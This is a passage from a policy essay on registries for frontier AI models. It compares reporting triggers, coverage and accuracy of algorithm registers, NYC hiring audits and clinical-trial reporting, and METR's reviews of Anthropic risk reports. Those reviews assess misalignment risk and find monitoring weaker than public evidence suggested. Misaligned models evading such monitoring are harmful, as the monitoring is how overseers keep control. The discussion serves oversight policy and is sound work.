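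The gap may also become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some employees wanted to stop training new ones. If a company kept its best models to itself, a release trigger would exempt the models that its staff considered too dangerous to sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for that, since most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

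California's reports on internal use are the most direct attempt so far to deal with this. They cover frontier models whether or not the developer ever releases them, so SB 53 goes further on this point than China's rules or the FDA's. But the state receives summaries of whatever assessments the developer has made, and the law does not require notice that a new model exists or that employees have begun to use it. Reports also arrive about three months apart, so a developer could start using a model the day after one report and not mention it until the next.

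At the current pace, models can improve a lot in three months. Anthropic's ability index rose by 10.5 points between its August and November internal models, more than the difference between Fable 5, released in June, and Fable 5.2.

A better trigger might be the first time a developer gives a new model real work, which is when a drug-style system could require permission. That would leave out experimental models that staff only test and discard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a cooling-off period after a new frontier model finishes training, during which the company would not use it for research into more capable AI. According to 机器之心, this period would last a number of days and leave time for safety tests. Its start would be a natural time to notify the government, because the developer would already have to record the date.

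Checking compliance would be difficult because, although releases are public, only employees know when a company starts using a model internally. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which helps. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of staff. An evaluator who could see which models employees were using could compare them with the company's filings.

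### Heron between the lines

The results for Heron depend heavily on which trigger a legislature happened to choose:

| Trigger | Must the developer file because of Heron? | When officials would first hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | No, since Heron has no listed purpose | Not through this route |
| EU notice above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, if it plans to offer Heron in Europe | Before training ends |
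| California's SB 53 | No | Not through this route |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Not through this route |
| Spending above $1 billion a year | Yes, if the developer spends that much | In the company's next regular report |

The last row assumes that lawmakers attach regular reporting to the spending test, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. That test is the only trigger in the table that would cover Heron even if the developer had only ever planned to use it internally. The EU's notice would come earlier, but only because the developer intended to release Heron in Europe.

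If Heron's developer started training a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer in California and, with enough revenue, would have to register in New York. Officials would then have the company's name and reports on the successor. Heron itself would remain below the threshold, so neither state's rules would cover the model the public was still using.

The firm that fine-tuned Heron would not have to file anything under any of these laws unless it sold the resulting model for one of the EU's listed purposes. Its fine-tuning was too small to meet the EU's one-third rule, and the model stayed below the American threshold.

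Both states count reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model, so another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of Heron's original training, would bring it to the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer made small monthly updates to Heron, it would need to keep a running total to know when the law began to apply. Nobody outside the company could tell which update had crossed the threshold.

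## Whether registry entries are complete, accurate and used

A law can have a sensible trigger and still leave officials with a poor record. Companies may not file, or may file late or wrongly, and nobody may read what they send. A useful record needs four properties:

- Coverage is the share of the things that belong in the record that actually have an entry.
- Accuracy is how well each entry matches the thing it describes.
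- Timeliness means that an entry arrives, and changes, soon enough to affect a decision.
- Use means that someone with the power to act reads the entry and acts when it shows a problem.

Failures in coverage, accuracy, timeliness and use compound quickly. Suppose a registry covers 80% of dangerous models, 80% of those entries are accurate, 80% of the accurate ones arrive in time, and officials act on 80% of those. Officials would then act on only about 41% (0.8⁴) of the dangerous models.

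Coverage is the hardest of the four to measure because the registry itself doesn't show which entries are missing. Counting them requires a second list to compare it with.

### Algorithm registers in European governments

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their own algorithms in September 2020. Each entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. Both registers started with only a few systems, such as Amsterdam's automated parking checks and Helsinki's chatbots. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned that such registers could become "ethics theater", because a city can describe its harmless systems carefully while public attention moves away from the harmful ones.

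The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, of which only about 5% were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory, and many of the systems were experiments.

Making registration compulsory does not by itself make a registry complete. In February 2024, the United Kingdom required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. In late November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since then and that the public list held nine records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, still very few for a whole government.

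### New York City's missing hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

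Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide whether theirs does, so two companies using identical software could have different duties. An employer with no public audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can measure compliance but not violations.

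A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits but the same pattern. They collected 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results.

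The audits that did appear were often incomplete. Each one reports an impact ratio, the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the highest share for any group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.84. But if the tool also selected 10 of another 40 applicants who did not give their sex, and all 40 were women, the true ratio would be (52/140) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no violation of the 0.8 rule, but that many of the tools could be violating it when missing data are taken into account.

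In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the first two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the website AI Audits USA. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

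The law's basic mistake was probably to rely mainly on complaints. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software screened her application has no reason to complain. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarizes the student study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

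### Late results on ClinicalTrials.gov

American law requires the sponsors of many medical trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and normally to post results there within a year of collecting the main data. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, including 41% that met the deadline.

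That record is poor, but researchers could measure it because sponsors register trials near the start, and the first entry shows that a second is due. New York's law requires no first entry, so a missing audit does not show that one was due. For frontier AI, the early notice of large training runs suggested earlier could serve as the first entry, because officials would then know to ask for the test results.

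ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps old versions of its entries, which lets outsiders check whether researchers changed their plans. A team led by Goldacre compared the published reports of 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had planned to measure. Only nine trials were reported properly. Reports of the others left out planned measurements or added new ones without saying so. The team sent the journals 58 letters of correction, but the journals published only 23.

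### What the FCC knows about its license holders

The FCC's licensing database shows who may transmit but is a poor guide to how they use their licenses. Perkins Coie's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking About Commercial Spectrum Usage for AI and Other Purposes* (2023) reports that information is limited on how heavily license holders use their frequencies, for what purposes, and even who they are. In 2014, another federal agency found that monitoring use in real time could help but would be expensive.

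Old entries are less of a problem because many wireless licenses end automatically if the holder does not build its system by a deadline. The holder has to tell the FCC that it has built, so entries without that notice are eventually removed. An AI registry could do the same with models that developers no longer run. It would still contain little information about how people used the remaining models, and that omission matters much more for a general-purpose model than for a radio tower.

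### What made people file

Medical journals produced the clearest improvement in any of these records. From September 2005, a group of leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Researchers badly wanted to publish, and an editor could check for a registration number in a minute.

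Chinese app stores similarly ask for a filing number before listing an AI product. Buyers could check registration too, for example if government agencies refused to buy unregistered models. But these checks work only where a company needs something from whoever is checking, so they would miss models that developers keep for internal use.

Penalties have had less effect than their size suggests. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that trial results are late, but it did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. *Null Compliance* calculates that New York's fines come to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer much more, so an employer may save money by illegally withholding an unfavorable audit that could invite one.

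Funding conditions also fail if nobody enforces them. The inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25, and the NIH continued to fund some of the researchers who had not reported.

Public naming seems to help, though other causes are hard to rule out. In 2015, the health news outlet STAT named major research institutions that were breaking the trial reporting law. The share of required results they had posted rose from 58% to 72% over the next two years, but federal officials were also tightening the rules. Britain's list of algorithms grew from nine records to 33 within about two months of the *Guardian* article, although some of the new records were probably already being prepared.

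Inspection can find companies that disclose nothing. The New York comptroller's staff found far more problems than the city did in the same 32 companies, so the quality of the inspection mattered as much as the decision to inspect.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

Frontier developers publish reports on the risks of their own models that are much longer than an ordinary registry entry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case into numbered claims, including one that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and identifies one model only as "Model 2", so readers can't match that part to a product.

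METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion but could not independently check whether Anthropic had described its tests and monitoring correctly.

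Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, and to its credit did neither. Still, when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews.

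Withheld material made a difference again in November, when the question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

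The public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would also have been true if the figure were 1.2, and a regulator would draw very different conclusions from the two figures about how soon to worry. A box on a form that records only whether a number is above or below a threshold has the same weakness. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report and much other unpublished data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

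Anthropic's February report used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. An earlier review, METR (2026), found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticized the survey's small sample and wording. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A registry clerk who checked only that every section was present would not have found these problems.

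Withheld material sometimes matters less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had asked it to remove was important to its conclusions, but only someone who has seen the removed material can judge that.

Even good reviews can arrive late. METR's October and November reviews covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July and came out 97 and 113 days later. By then Anthropic was using stronger models internally.

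### Public or confidential entries

Some secrecy is justified, because a public registry that included a working method for getting around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to let independent evaluators with inside access, such as METR, publish their conclusions.

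In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that developers should publish their evidence in detail, not just their conclusions. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who gain much less from fast progress, could join the argument about how much risk is acceptable. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from one who is friendly to the developer, which is nearly impossible if they see only a verdict. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, so an official would have little to check.

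The hardest case for Cotra's view is evidence that is useful for safety and dangerous to publish for the same reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's research speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The information is a trade secret, but the safety concern is also plausible, since anyone worried about the pace of AI research should not want every developer to learn how to double it. Outsiders cannot tell whether commercial or safety motives mattered more.

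Making filings public can also make filers less honest. New York's employers had reason to hide bad audits, and AI developers would have one more reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Confidential filing removes some of that pressure, but then only the officials who receive the filings can read them, and New York City's officials missed most of what the state's auditors found.

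A reasonable compromise is to make the secrecy itself public. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that it had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Neither government discussed earlier does as much: China publishes only the filings it accepts, and the American framework for frontier models is unpublished. For Heron, the invented model, a split entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Who could read it | Why |
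|---|---|---|
| Developer, model version and filing dates | Everyone | Buyers can check it, and late filings become visible |
| Earlier versions of the entry | Everyone | Nobody can quietly replace a bad result |
| Kinds of safety test and overall results | Everyone | Outsiders can compare Heron with other models |
| Ways around the safeguards | Officials and evaluators | Attackers could use them |
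| Training methods | Officials and evaluators | Competitors could copy them |
| A list of what is missing from the public part, and whether it changed the evaluator's view | Everyone | Readers know how far to trust the rest |

With the last row, readers of Anthropic's August report would have known that the company's monitoring looked better in public than in private. An evaluator would write the row, so it would add little to the developer's work.

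The authority should also have to report on itself. It could publish how many entries it had received, checked against other evidence and acted on, without revealing anything about Heron. If New York City had published such figures, its finding of only one problem among 32 companies might have looked suspicious well before the state audit.
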